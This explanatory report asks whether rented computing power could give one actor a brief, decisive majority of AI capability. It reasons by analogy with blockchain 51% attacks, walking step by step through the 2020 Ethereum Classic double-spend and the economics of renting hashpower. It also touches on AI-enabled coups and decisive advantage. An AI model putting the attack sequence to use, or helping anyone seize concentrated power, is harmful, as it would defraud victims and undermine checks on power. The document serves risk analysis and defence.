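# Can rented computing power give one actor a brief, decisive majority of AI capability?

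## Hashpower, AI compute and the idea of a rented majority

An actor has a rented majority when renting temporarily gives it control of more of a resource than all its rivals have together. The idea comes from cryptocurrency. Many cryptocurrencies record payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central keeper, and some blockchains accept whichever version of the ledger has the most computation behind it. Anyone with money can rent computation by the hour, and thieves have rented enough to reverse their own payments on small blockchains such as Ethereum Classic. AI also runs on computation, and several leading AI developers rent nearly all they use. An actor with enough money might therefore try to control more AI computing capacity than its competitors combined for some days or weeks. It is unclear whether the market would allow this or whether it would matter after the rental ended,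 and the blockchain case helps less with the second question than it first appears to.

### Proof of work and the majority attack

A digital coin is only a record, so its holder could spend it twice unless somebody keeps an agreed order of payments. Banks do this for ordinary money. In *Bitcoin* (2008), the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto proposed replacing the bank with proof of work, a method that makes rewriting the order of payments take a great deal of computing power.

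1. Users broadcast their payments to a network of computers. The operators who compete to extend the ledger are the miners.
2. Each miner gathers new payments into a block and adds a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the block before. The miner's machines then try one number after another until the hash of the new block begins with a required run of zeros. Trial and error is the only known way to find such a number.
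3. The first miner to succeed broadcasts the block and collects a reward in coins. Everyone else can check the answer with a single calculation.
4. The other miners start work on the next block, on top of that one. If two versions of the ledger are in circulation, they follow the one with more work in it.

Hashpower, or hash rate, is the number of guesses per second that miners make. Nakamoto wrote of the "longest" chain of blocks, but *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) points out that the software compares total work, not the number of blocks.

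Because every block contains the hash of its predecessor, an attacker who wants to change an old payment has to redo that block and all the later ones, then overtake the honest miners, who keep adding blocks in the meantime. Nakamoto modelled this as a race in which honest miners find the next block with probability *p* and the attacker finds it with probability *q*. An attacker who is *z* blocks behind eventually catches up with probability (*q*/*p*)^*z* if *q* is smaller than *p*, and with probability 1 otherwise. An attacker six blocks behind has about a 0.6% chance with 30% of the hashpower and about a 30% chance with 45%. Nakamoto also worked out how long a recipient should wait before relying on a payment, allowing for blocks that the attacker has been preparing in secret. To keep the risk below 0.1%, the recipient needs 5 further blocks against an attacker with 10% of the hashpower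 and 340 against one with 45%, while no wait is long enough against an attacker with half or more.

A majority attack, or 51% attack, uses that certainty to rewrite recent history. In the usual form, described by Moroz and colleagues, the attacker sends coins to a victim such as a currency exchange, waits until the exchange treats the payment as final, sells the coins for dollars and withdraws the money. Meanwhile, the attacker mines a private version of the ledger in which the same coins went back to the attacker. Once that version contains more work than the public one, the attacker publishes it, and all miners who follow the rule switch to it. Replacing the recent blocks is called a reorganisation, or reorg, and using one to spend the same coins twice is called a double-spend. As Nakamoto noted, other participants still reject invalid payments, so the attacker cannot create money from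 nothing or take other people's coins, and can only take back coins that the attacker recently spent.

Two features of this arrangement suit a renter. First, its security is what Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, calls "memoryless". A proof-of-work ledger is as safe at any moment as the honest hashpower then at work, and years of earlier honest mining add nothing to the defence against a reorg of the last few hours. Second, unless someone mounts a counterattack, the rewritten history remains the accepted one after the rented machines have gone, because the honest miners are now building on it.

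Nakamoto considered an attacker with more hashpower than everyone else combined, and expected them to prefer honest mining because fraud would undermine the value of their own coins. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who owns the machines and plans to keep mining with them, but much weaker for one who rents them for a few hours.

### AI compute

In AI, compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run their systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google makes a rival type, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The definition in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by over 100 experts, also includes the supporting software and infrastructure, which a renter needs as much as the chips.

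A cluster is compute that works as a single system. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that developers usually concentrate a cluster in one large data centre because communication between distant chips reduces efficiency. Mining doesn't have this constraint because each guess is independent of the others, so a thousand machines in a thousand garages do the same work as a thousand in one hall. But ten thousand AI chips spread over forty providers may be much less useful than ten thousand in one building, depending on the job.

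The two main kinds of job are training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal settings, or weights, using very large amounts of data. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most compute and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Later stages refine the result. Inference means running a trained model, as when a user asks a question or a company has the model work on its software. Inference used to be less of a concern, but newer reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they get better results on hard problems when given more compute at the time of use. An actor who already has a good model can therefore benefit from additional chips without training anything.

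Since fleets contain many kinds of chip, analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a set of public estimates from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), after a widely used Nvidia GPU. The conversion takes a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips:

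H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

A TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 about two thirds as many. A fleet with 100,000 of each chip therefore totals roughly 400,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

H100e measures theoretical speed, so it is good enough for comparing who has more chips but is a rough guide to who can do more with them. It leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software, all of which affect how much work the fleet does. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 give an idea of the gap. Over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

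### Owners, tenants and terms

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes most of the world's AI compute to five American companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. All but Meta run large cloud businesses, which rent part of that capacity to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the most capable level), own very little of their hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory can use only the share of chips that their parent companies allot to them. SpaceX both develops frontier models and now rents capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

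Cloud companies let compute on three main sorts of terms, and the differences matter a great deal to anyone in a hurry.

Reserved capacity comes with a fixed-term contract. *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*, the price list of Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, lists a standard commitment of one or three years, though customers can also book a block of clustered GPUs. Google Cloud takes bookings of up to 90 days for some of its clusters. The customer has exclusive use of the capacity for the term and can rely on having it.

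On-demand capacity requires no commitment. The customer starts a machine, pays by the second or the hour, and keeps it until the work is done. But Google promises only its best effort to have a machine available when the customer requests one. It offers this option for general GPU work but does not list it for tightly connected clusters, which customers must book, queue for or take on spot terms.

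Spot capacity is spare computing power that a provider rents out at a steep discount and may take back at any time. According to AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices*, the warning normally comes two minutes before the interruption. A majority built on spot machines would last only as long as the providers had no other use for them.

### What a majority could be a majority of

In mining, "majority" has only one meaning: most of the work that the protocol counts. Whoever does that work decides the blockchain's recent history. In AI, the word can refer to at least four things, and an argument that switches between them will reach conclusions it hasn't justified.

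A majority of AI compute can mean owning most of the world's AI chips. By this measure, a cloud company might look dominant even while its customers use much of its fleet. Unlike data or a published algorithm, a chip that one user occupies is unavailable to others. While Google is renting a TPU to Anthropic, for example, Google DeepMind can't use it.

A majority of AI capability can mean most of the chips in use, and this is the sense in which someone could rent a majority. Compute that an actor cannot redirect should not count towards a sudden majority. For example, cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that the developer may have no operational control over that hardware and may be unable to move it to research.

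A third meaning is superior capability, meaning what AI systems can do and how well. Sastry and colleagues list data, algorithms and skilled people alongside compute as inputs to capability, and state that compute alone does not determine it. Hashpower adds up, so "more than all the others combined" is a definite quantity. How capabilities combine depends on the task, so a claim that one actor exceeds its rivals' combined capability is definite only for a specified task. If two laboratories' models fail at the same problem, having both does not solve it, but two laboratories that each search software for flaws may well find more between them than either would alone.

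The last is power over outcomes, such as control of a market, a network or a state. AI capability can contribute to this power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers a small group with exclusive access to AI that excels at weapons design, persuasion and cyberattack. But holding 51% of the world's AI chips does not automatically confer such power. The halfway mark matters in Bitcoin because of how the software works. In AI it is a convenient benchmark, and the threshold for any given harm could be far lower or higher.

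On this last measure, a lead would be dangerous if it became permanent. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to secure lasting control that rivals cannot reverse. Some AI safety plans depend on nobody gaining one. They rely on the multipolar safety assumption, which holds that several comparably strong AI developers or systems will keep any one of them in check. *The Polarity Problem* defends a version of this assumption, arguing that humans are less likely to lose power in a world with several superintelligent systems than in a world with one. A rental market matters to the assumption because it might let the balance of capability shift before an observer who counts chip purchases would notice.

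### The four tests

An analyst can break the question into four tests, taken in order. *R* is the total compute the rivals use, *a* is the compute the would-be leader already has, and *x* is the compute it rents.

1. How much compute must the actor exceed? If the rented chips come from outside the rivals' fleets, the condition is *a* + *x* > *R*. If they come out of those fleets, each chip counts twice, and the condition becomes *a* + *x* > *R* − *x*. A newcomer facing rivals with 100 units would need more than 100 in the first case and more than 50 in the second, though rivals on long contracts will not readily give theirs up. If the required amount is more than anyone could gather from any source, there is no rented majority to worry about. If enough chips exist in other hands, the majority is physically possible, and the argument moves to the market.

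2. Can the actor rent that much in time? The rentable ratio is the capacity available at short notice divided by the capacity that the actor must exceed. Below 1, a newcomer cannot rent a majority at short notice, whatever its budget. A developer with a large fleet of its own needs to cover only the gap *R* − *a*, so the same market might be too thin for a stranger and deep enough for an incumbent. A ratio above 1 means that the chips are there to rent. The renter's own demand will still push up the price, and the providers still have to agree.

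3. Does the compute turn into capability? The renter needs a model, or the data and staff to make one, and work that many chips can share before the lease runs out. A no here leaves the renter with a very large bill and a majority of chips in name only. A yes means a real lead in some task for as long as the rental lasts.

4. Does anything last after the rental ends? The chips go back, but the weights of a newly trained model stay with the renter, and so does anything the renter learned or stole. If nothing of consequence remains, the episode was a passing one, although it may have done harm while it lasted. If something does remain, the analyst still has to ask whether rivals could catch up with it or undo it, because an effect can be lasting without amounting to a decisive advantage.

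If the answer to either of the first two tests is no, a rented majority is ruled out, but two other risks remain. One is that a renter may need only a modest cluster to do serious harm. Sastry and colleagues caution that some small-scale uses of compute could pose major dangers, and the first test doesn't apply to them. The other risk comes from actors who buy their chips or lease them for years, since the third and fourth tests apply equally to them. If the answers to those two tests are yes but the short-term market is too thin, the concern shifts from short-term renters to the companies that already hold the largest fleets of chips.

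## How rented hashpower overpowered small blockchains

The best-documented case of a rented majority is the attack on Ethereum Classic, a smaller relative of Ethereum, on 31 July and 1 August 2020. The attacker mined a private version of the ledger for about twelve hours and used it to spend $5.6 million worth of coins (807,260 ETC) twice.

### One double-spend in order

The evidence survives because a bug kept a program run by Bitquery, a blockchain data company, from switching to the attacker's chain. The program therefore still had the history that most of the network had discarded. Bitquery saved that history, collected the replacement with different software, and compared the two. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* gives the following sequence, with times in UTC.

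1. Between 29 and 31 July, the attacker withdrew about 807,000 ETC from an exchange into five wallets. Bitquery's best guess was that the exchange was OKEx, and the head of another analysis firm confirmed it.
2. At 16:36 on 31 July, the attacker began mining in secret. Everyone else carried on with the public chain.
3. Between 17:00 and 17:40, the attacker wrote payments into the hidden blocks that moved the coins to other wallets under the attacker's control. The whole secret chain contained only 11 transactions.
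4. From 18:00 until 02:50 the next morning, the attacker deposited the same coins at the exchange on the public chain, in small amounts and through intermediary wallets. The exchange had no reason to doubt these deposits and credited them.
5. The attacker then had hours to sell the credited coins for dollars or bitcoin and withdraw the proceeds. The blockchain doesn't record what happens inside an exchange, so Bitquery inferred this step.
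6. At 04:53 on 1 August, the attacker released the secret chain. It contained more work than the public one, so nodes that followed the usual rule switched to it. The deposits disappeared from the ledger and the coins were back with the attacker.

The secret chain has to branch off before the deposit it will erase, and the attacker has to stay ahead until the victim has paid out. The victim's waiting period therefore sets a minimum length for the rental. Bitquery points out that a longer attack also helps the attacker, because small deposits spread over many hours attract less attention.

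Bitquery estimated that the hashpower cost 17.5 bitcoin, or about $192,000, at double the usual price. The attacker also earned about 13,000 ETC in block rewards, worth roughly $90,000 at the same exchange rate. The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) reports a reorg of 3,693 blocks, while the range of block numbers in Bitquery's account contains 3,615.

### The attacks of 2018 to 2020

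The largest known theft of this kind hit Bitcoin Gold, a 2017 offshoot of Bitcoin. Between 16 and 19 May 2018, attackers double-spent about $17.5 million at the exchange Bittrex, according to Moroz and colleagues. Press reports often round this to $18 million.

Bitcoin Gold suffered two more reorgs in January 2020, each about 15 blocks deep, with double-spends totaling about $70,000. At the time, the exchange Binance let customers withdraw Bitcoin Gold after 12 confirmations, or 12 blocks since the deposit, so the reorgs were just deep enough to erase a deposit after it could be withdrawn. The $70,000 may not have been lost, though. The Bitcoin Gold team said in a statement reproduced by CriptoNoticias that the exchanges' risk controls had probably defeated one or both attempts.

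Ethereum Classic's first serious trouble came between 5 and 8 January 2019, when it suffered 12 attacks, according to Moroz and colleagues. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Blockchain Attacks and the Fight for Immutability* (2019) puts the amount double-spent at 219,500 ETC, then worth $1.1 million.

The theft of 31 July 2020 was the first of three attacks that many accounts group as the August attacks. The second began on 5 August. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* describes how the attacker secretly built a chain of 4,236 blocks over about 15 hours. Bitquery concluded that the same person or group carried out both attacks, because the method was the same and the coins came from the first theft. The attacker tried to double-spend 465,444 ETC ($3.3 million), and Bitquery traced about $1.68 million of that to victims. Around $1 million came from the exchange Bitfinex and the rest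 from a service that Bitquery could not identify.

The third attack came on 29 August and replaced over 7,000 blocks. When The Block reported the attack two days later, the loss was still unclear. A mining company quoted in the report said the replaced blocks represented about two days of mining, but 7,000 blocks would take about one day at the pace of the first two attacks, which was nearly 300 blocks an hour.

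Other coins lost much less. CryptoSlate's *Explained* quotes an analysis of Vertcoin that found 22 deep reorgs in 2018, 15 of them with double-spends, and a possible theft of over $100,000. Litecoin Cash had six reorgs of 40 to 100 blocks within four days in July 2019, for a total of about $50,000. In the same month, somebody rewrote Expanse's ledger to double-spend about $10. Moroz and colleagues take thefts like this as a sign of how cheap the attacks had become. They also report that thieves took over $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in 56 prominent attacks between 2014 and 2018, and that double-spends account for far less than methods such as stealing passwords and keys.

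### How sure it is that the attackers rented

The evidence for renting is good for one of these attacks and thin for several others.

The evidence that the attacker rented hashpower to attack Ethereum Classic on 31 July 2020 comes from the timing of price changes on NiceHash, a Slovenia-based marketplace where owners of mining machines rent out their hashpower. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic 51% Chain Attack July 31, 2020* shows that the price of the relevant kind of hashpower jumped when the attack started, reached the highest level ever recorded on that market, and fell when the attack ended. Bitquery says this "could be chance". That seems unlikely, because an ordinary buyer would have had no reason to follow the timetable of a secret attack. Still, Bitquery did not trace an order or a payment from the attacker to NiceHash.

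It is less certain how much the attacker paid for hashpower than that it rented some. Bitquery took a price from the chart, 5 bitcoin a day for each terahash per second (TH/s, a trillion guesses per second), and multiplied it by half a day and by 7 TH/s. The 7 TH/s figure is right only if the attacker rented everything on offer. The often-quoted $192,000 is a rough estimate, and Bitquery's first article valued the same 17.5 bitcoin at $170,000. Even at three times the estimated rent, though, the attacker would have come out about $5 million ahead.

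For the second attack, Bitquery says only that the hashpower "probably" came from the same market, again because of the price and volume at the time. Forkast.News attributes all three attacks to rented hashpower, but the Bitquery analysis it cites covers only the first two. The Bitcoin Gold team said the evidence pointed to NiceHash for the attacks of January 2020. Moroz and colleagues do not identify a seller for the much larger Bitcoin Gold theft of May 2018 or for the January 2019 attack on Ethereum Classic.

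NiceHash told its critics that it "does not support or enable 51% attacks", but conceded that an attacker's pool might abuse its hashpower. It compared itself to an internet provider, which can't guarantee that all the traffic on its network is harmless, and argued that each blockchain's community was responsible for that blockchain's security.

### Why Bitcoin was safe and Expanse was not

The best predictor of who could become a victim is the rentable ratio. Moroz and colleagues give figures for February 2020 from which it can be worked out:

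| Blockchain | Hashpower for sale on NiceHash | Hashpower of the network | Rentable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 500 PH/s | about 100,000 PH/s | 0.005 |
| Ethereum | 3 TH/s | about 150 TH/s | 0.02 |
| Expanse | 70 times the network's | – | 70 |

(One PH/s is a thousand TH/s. Bitcoin and Ethereum use different kinds of guess, so their rates are not comparable with each other.)

A buyer who rented all the hashpower on NiceHash would have had half a percent of what an attack on Bitcoin required. Moroz and colleagues know of no double-spend attack that used hashpower against Bitcoin or Ethereum between 2015 and early 2020, although both carried many transactions large enough to attract thieves.

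Ethereum and Ethereum Classic are especially useful to compare because the same machines could mine both. The 7 TH/s available to rent in July 2020 was of the same order of magnitude as Ethereum Classic's hash rate, according to Bitquery. It was about 3.5% of Ethereum's, which The Block put at 202 TH/s a month later. The size of the rental market depended on how much hardware Ethereum had attracted, and Ethereum Classic was small enough for the spare hardware to overwhelm it.

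Bitcoin had a further protection because its miners invest heavily in equipment in advance and are reluctant to rent out much of it, as Lovejoy (2020) notes in *Reorgs on Bitcoin Gold*. Miners whose machines are built for one coin have good reason not to help a stranger damage it, while those who can switch their machines to another coin have less to lose. Moroz and colleagues expected rental markets to grow, so the 2020 ratios may be very different today.

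A high ratio does not make an attack worthwhile. Expanse was by far the easiest target in the table, and its attacker got $10. A network with a low ratio can still be overpowered by hashpower that isn't rented. Bitcoin Cash uses the same kind of guess as Bitcoin, so in February 2020 one of the larger Bitcoin mining pools could have redirected its members' machines there and had more than three times the network's total hashpower.

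However, a pool operator's control over other people's machines can be fragile. In 2014, the pool Ghash.io passed 51% of Bitcoin's hashpower. Its users threatened to leave, and the operator promised to stay below 40% in future.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025, a blockchain project called Qubic tried to assemble hashpower by paying miners bonuses rather than renting machines on a marketplace. It directed its miners at Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for private payments, and advertised the result as a "51% takeover". Qubic reported that it sold the Monero they mined to fund the bonuses and purchases of its own token. This method can reach machines that are not for rent, but the recruiter has to keep paying owners more than they could earn from other uses of their machines.

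Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, checked the claim. Monero's blocks do not reveal who mined them, so they combined telltale patterns in the blocks, records that Monero users had collected from Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic disclosed after each week ended. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, an average share of 23.38%. In some hours its share came close to 50% or briefly exceeded it, but it did not reach 51% over any full day or week.

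Qubic may not have had most of the hashpower even in the hours when it found more than half the blocks. Monero produces only about 30 blocks an hour, so luck strongly affects a miner's hourly share. Lee and Kim estimate that Qubic had 35% of the hashpower during the first of its ten most suspicious periods. A miner with a steady 35% would find more than half the blocks in about 3% of hours, or nearly once a day on average.

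Qubic used the hashpower it had for selfish mining. A selfish miner keeps new blocks secret and publishes them at a chosen moment, so that other miners waste effort on blocks that the network discards. In theory, a miner with less than half the hashpower can earn more than its fair share of the rewards this way. But Qubic got 11,045 blocks into the ledger over the ten periods and the gaps that followed them, 4% fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

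Monero was still disrupted. Lee and Kim found more discarded blocks and deeper reorgs when Qubic was active. The Defiant repeats the claim that Qubic held a majority, which their measurements do not support, but it also reports a reorg that undid about 18 blocks and sent about 117 transactions back to the queue. Qubic may have wanted publicity more than mining income. If so, any boost to its token's price did not last. Between 1 August and 17 October 2025, the token's price fell by 43%, while Monero's fell by 1%.

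### What the victims changed

The simplest defence is to wait longer before treating a deposit as final. After the attacks of January 2020, Binance raised its requirement for Bitcoin Gold withdrawals from 12 to 20 confirmations. Lovejoy thought even tens of confirmations were far too few. Finance Magnates' *Bitcoin Gold Suffers 51% Attack, $72,000 in BTG Double Spend* reports Lovejoy's estimate that each reorg in the January attacks cost about $1,700 to produce and earned the attacker about the same amount in block rewards.

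A longer wait makes the attacker rent for longer, but the attacker also collects more block rewards, so waiting deters an attack only if each extra block costs more than it brings in. In *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, Badertscher, Lu and Zikas show how to choose a waiting period long enough to make an attack irrational, given the cost of hashpower, the block rewards and the payoff from a successful attack. Their calculation assumes an attacker who responds to profit, so it is less reassuring against someone who wants to do damage and is willing to lose money. The required wait can also be longer than customers would like. An exchange would have had to hold deposits for more than 12 hours to be safe from the attack of 31 July 2020.

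Other victims changed the protocol. After the theft of May 2018, Bitcoin Gold moved to a new hash function so that hashpower built up for the old one would be useless. By January 2020, attackers were back with enough hashpower for the new function, apparently from NiceHash.

Ethereum Classic adopted a rule called MESS, under which nodes demand extra work from a rival chain that would replace a long stretch of history. Badertscher and colleagues warn that MESS "may not provide robust security". The company ETC Labs also planned to watch for sudden changes in hash rate, work with miners to keep it steady, and eventually change the mining algorithm. ETC Labs had a strong incentive to act because major exchanges had told The Block that they might stop trading the coin.

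In the clearest success, defenders noticed an attack and agreed to ignore its result. The Block's *Bitcoin Gold devs say they stopped an 'extremely long' block reorganization attack* (2020) describes an attacker who mined over 1,300 secret blocks in nearly ten days and released them on 10 July 2020. The Bitcoin Gold team had detected the attack early and privately given mining pools and exchanges updated software with a checkpoint, an instruction to accept only chains that contain a particular honest block. Their computers automatically rejected the attacker's chain, and the attacker failed to collect about $75,000.

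A checkpoint works because it overrides the rule that the chain with the most work wins. It also lets a small group decide which history is the honest one, and proof of work was supposed to make that kind of authority unnecessary. The group must also discover the attack while it is still under way. Exchanges trading Ethereum Classic learned of the attack only when the attacker published the blocks.

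Victims can also counterattack by renting hashpower to restore the original chain. In February 2020, Moroz and colleagues recorded eight reorgs on Bitcoin Gold, four of which looked like counterattacks. In one case, the two sides seem to have overturned each other's work for four rounds. Their model suggests that a credible threat to counterattack can prevent attacks altogether if the victim has more to lose by giving up than the attacker does. The victim needs access to the same rental market and software that can react at once, and few victims had such software ready.

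Monero's supporters monitored Qubic's network, reconstructed some of its secret blocks and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and later by withholding parts of the blocks until release. Lee and Kim could not establish that the supporters' effort changed which blocks the network accepted, but it supplied much of the evidence against the 51% claim.

### Incidents in 2026

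No rented majority attack has been widely reported in 2026, though some events looked similar. In April, Litecoin's network reversed 13 blocks, and attackers used the confusion to attempt double-spends against services that swap one cryptocurrency for another. The cause was a software flaw, according to The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* (2026). CryptoPotato's *Here’s How Litecoin (LTC) Contained a Massive MWEB Exploit* explains that the flaw stalled some miners with up-to-date software while others kept extending an invalid chain. Reversing the blocks repaired the damage, and causing it had not required a majority of hashpower.

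CoinLab's *Braiins* (2026) reports that on 20 November an attacker forged a network route to steal the use of between 0.6 and 1.9 EH/s of Bitcoin hashpower (one EH/s is a thousand PH/s) from over 1,000 mining sites, for between 6 and 49 minutes. That was far from a majority, and would have been less than 2% of the total even in February 2020, when Bitcoin's hash rate was far lower.

Qubic announced in January that it was building a system to mine Dogecoin, according to MEXC's *Qubic Says Dogecoin Mining Build Is Underway, Revives 51% Attack Fears* (2026). Dogecoin would be much harder to overpower than Monero. 21Shares' *Qubic turns its attention to Dogecoin* estimates that a newcomer would need about $2.85 billion of specialised hardware, because it would have to match the whole existing network before it could exceed it.

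### What an analyst should take from the record

The successful thefts shared several conditions. Suitable machines existed in large numbers outside the honest network, and the attacker could control enough of them for long enough. Before anyone recognised the attack and organised a response, the victim handed over something valuable that it could not take back. Once the attacker published the secret chain, the network's software made it the official history.

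A theft could not succeed if any of these conditions was missing. The rental market was too small to overpower Bitcoin or Ethereum. The attacker who targeted Bitcoin Gold in July 2020 built a very long chain, but the defenders found out and changed the rule that would have made the network accept it. Someone who rents AI chips would have no such rule to rely on.

Whether a miner has a majority also depends on the period measured. *Mitigating 51% Attacks in Blockchain Systems Through Early Detection and Checkpoint-Based Defense* (2026) defines a miner's share as its hash rate at a given moment divided by the network's, and stresses that passing 50% does not guarantee a successful attack, because the attacker also has to sustain the lead.

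If a miner's share of blocks is measured over too short a period, the miner can appear to have a majority through luck, as Qubic may have in its best hours on Monero. A real majority can also be missed if the period is too long. The attacker of 31 July 2020 replaced every block on Ethereum Classic for 12 hours, but those blocks would make up less than 2% of a month's total.

An attacker's share of computing power should be measured over the time they need to do the harm. For a double-spend, this is roughly the time from the start of the secret chain until the victim has paid out. For AI compute, it is the length of the job the renter wants to finish, so quarterly figures on who controls the world's chips could easily miss a two-week rental.

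## Working out the price of a rented majority on a blockchain

An attacker who rents most of a blockchain's hashpower gets much of the rent back, because the attacker's blocks earn the usual rewards once they become the official history. The price of the attack is therefore the rent minus those rewards. Moroz and colleagues reduce it to a short formula:

net cost = (market impact + fall in coin price) × confirmation period × block reward

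Market impact is the fraction by which the renter's own demand raises the rental price. The fall in the coin's price is also a fraction, and the confirmation period is the number of blocks the victim waits. Suppose that each block pays $1,000, the victim waits 20 blocks, the attacker's demand raises rents by 10%, and news of the attack lowers the coin's price by 5%. The net cost is (0.10 + 0.05) × 20 × $1,000, or $3,000, although the attacker needs $22,000 to pay the rent.

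### Why honest miners roughly break even

The formula is based on the link between what a network pays its miners and how much hashpower it attracts, as described in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2018). Let *B* be the block reward in dollars, including transaction fees. Let *n* be the number of guesses honest miners make to find one block, and *c* the usual cost of a guess. Together, the miners spend *nc* on each block and receive *B*.

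If *nc* is less than *B*, mining is profitable and anyone who can get hold of a machine has a reason to join. A newcomer who adds a small amount of hashpower, ε, expects to win a share ε/(*n* + ε) of the rewards and pays ε*c*. Joining is worthwhile as long as *B*/(*n* + ε) is greater than *c*, so newcomers keep arriving until the profit has gone. If *nc* is more than *B*, miners lose money and some of them switch off. The process settles at

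*n* = *B*/*c*, which is the same as *nc* = *B*.

This is the free-entry condition. The cost *c* includes a normal return on the equipment, so miners who break even still earn that return.

Bissias, Böhme and colleagues (2020), in *Pricing Security in Proof-of-Work Systems*, found that market prices alone predicted how miners divided their hashpower between Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash from January 2018 to August 2020, with an error below 0.6%. This is good evidence that miners move to the better-paying coin, but it doesn't show that their profits fall to zero. Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021), in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, argue that miners keep some profit because the most efficient ones run out of cheap electricity before they can expand enough to compete it away. They also find that Bitcoin's hashpower rises less than proportionally with its rewards. A network whose miners earn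 a profit has less hashpower than *B*/*c*, so it is somewhat easier to overpower than the formula implies.

### From the rent to the net cost

The rest of the proof tracks the attacker's spending and income. The attacker rents β times the honest hashpower, where β is more than 1, and needs to produce *e* blocks, the length of the confirmation period. Market impact is κ, and the fall in the coin's price is Δ.

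1. The attacker rents β*n* of hashpower at a price of (1 + κ)*c*. This costs (1 + κ)β*nc* for each block time, meaning the time in which honest miners find one block.
2. With β times the honest hashpower, the attacker finds blocks β times as fast, so *e* blocks take *e*/β block times.
3. Multiplying the two gives a rent of (1 + κ)*enc*. The size of the majority has cancelled out, because twice the hashpower costs twice as much per hour but finishes in half the time.
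4. Free entry means that *nc* = *B*, so the rent is (1 + κ)*eB*.
5. The attacker's blocks earn *e* rewards, paid in a coin that has lost a fraction Δ of its value. They are worth (1 − Δ)*eB*.
6. Rent minus rewards is (1 + κ)*eB* − (1 − Δ)*eB* = (κ + Δ)*eB*.

The reorg discards the honest miners' blocks, and the rewards they would have earned go to repaying the attacker, so the honest miners in effect finance most of the attack.

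A theft of value *V* is profitable when *V* exceeds (κ + Δ)*eB*. The network can raise the reward *B* and the victim can lengthen the waiting period *e*, but both only multiply κ + Δ. If the attacker can rent a majority without moving the price, and the coin keeps its value afterwards, κ + Δ is zero. The attack then has no net cost, and no reward or waiting period is large enough to prevent it. Budish derives the same result in the later paper, *Trust at Scale*, as a benchmark rather than a realistic case. The 2018 version of the model did not produce this result because it assumed that the attacker could collect rewards only at the honest miners' pace.

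### How large a majority to rent

The proof treats mining as a steady process, but blocks arrive at random intervals, so an attacker with a bare majority may take a long time to get ahead. Budish calculates the averages for an attack that has to outlast 12 honest blocks, or about two hours on Bitcoin. An attacker with 51% of the total hashpower needs almost 57 block times and pays rent equal to 59 block rewards, before any market impact. With 60%, the attack takes about 13 block times and the rent is 20 block rewards. Pricing a "51% attack" at exactly 51% therefore overestimates the cost. The extra blocks in a longer attack earn rewards, but on each one the attacker pays the higher rental price and loses money as the coin falls in value.

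Budish takes the cheapest case, an attack costing about 20 block rewards, and assumes the attacker recovers none of that cost. To deter theft, each block would then have to pay miners 5% of what the attacker could steal. Deterring a $1 billion theft would take $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year. Bitcoin's miners have earned about $250,000 per block in recent years, which by this reckoning deters only thefts below $5 million. Much larger payments cross Bitcoin every day, so something other than the rent must be protecting them. One explanation is the shortage of hashpower to rent, and another is the specialised machines discussed below.

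### What Ethereum Classic's attacker paid

Bitquery published enough data on the attack of 31 July and 1 August 2020 to estimate the market impact. The estimate is this report's own.

In the model, the rent is (1 + κ)*eB* and the rewards are worth *eB* before any fall in the coin's price, so dividing the rent by the rewards gives 1 + κ. A rent of $192,000 and rewards of $90,000 give a ratio of 2.1. The market impact, κ, is therefore about 1.1, so the attacker paid a little over twice the break-even price.

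Both the rent and the rewards are uncertain. The rent may have been $170,000, the figure in Bitquery's first article. The rewards cover all 4,280 blocks that the attacker's address mined over four days, not just the 3,615 in the replaced stretch of history. Scaling the rewards to those 3,615 blocks gives about $76,000.

| Rent | Rewards counted | Implied market impact (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| $170,000 | $90,000 (all blocks) | 0.9 |
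| $192,000 | $90,000 (all blocks) | 1.1 |
| $170,000 | $76,000 (replaced blocks) | 1.2 |
| $192,000 | $76,000 (replaced blocks) | 1.5 |

All four rows assume that the attacker rented the whole 7 TH/s on offer and that honest miners were breaking even. They also assume that the network's difficulty, the amount of work required for each block, did not rise on the secret chain. Budish points out that a rise would leave the attacker with fewer rewards for the same work. If difficulty did rise, part of what looks like market impact in the table was extra work, and the true κ was lower.

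Bitquery reported that the price doubled from its usual level, which would make κ equal to 1. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the rent and the doubling come from the same price chart. The doubling does suggest that free entry roughly held, because at the usual price the same hashpower would have cost about $96,000 and earned $90,000.

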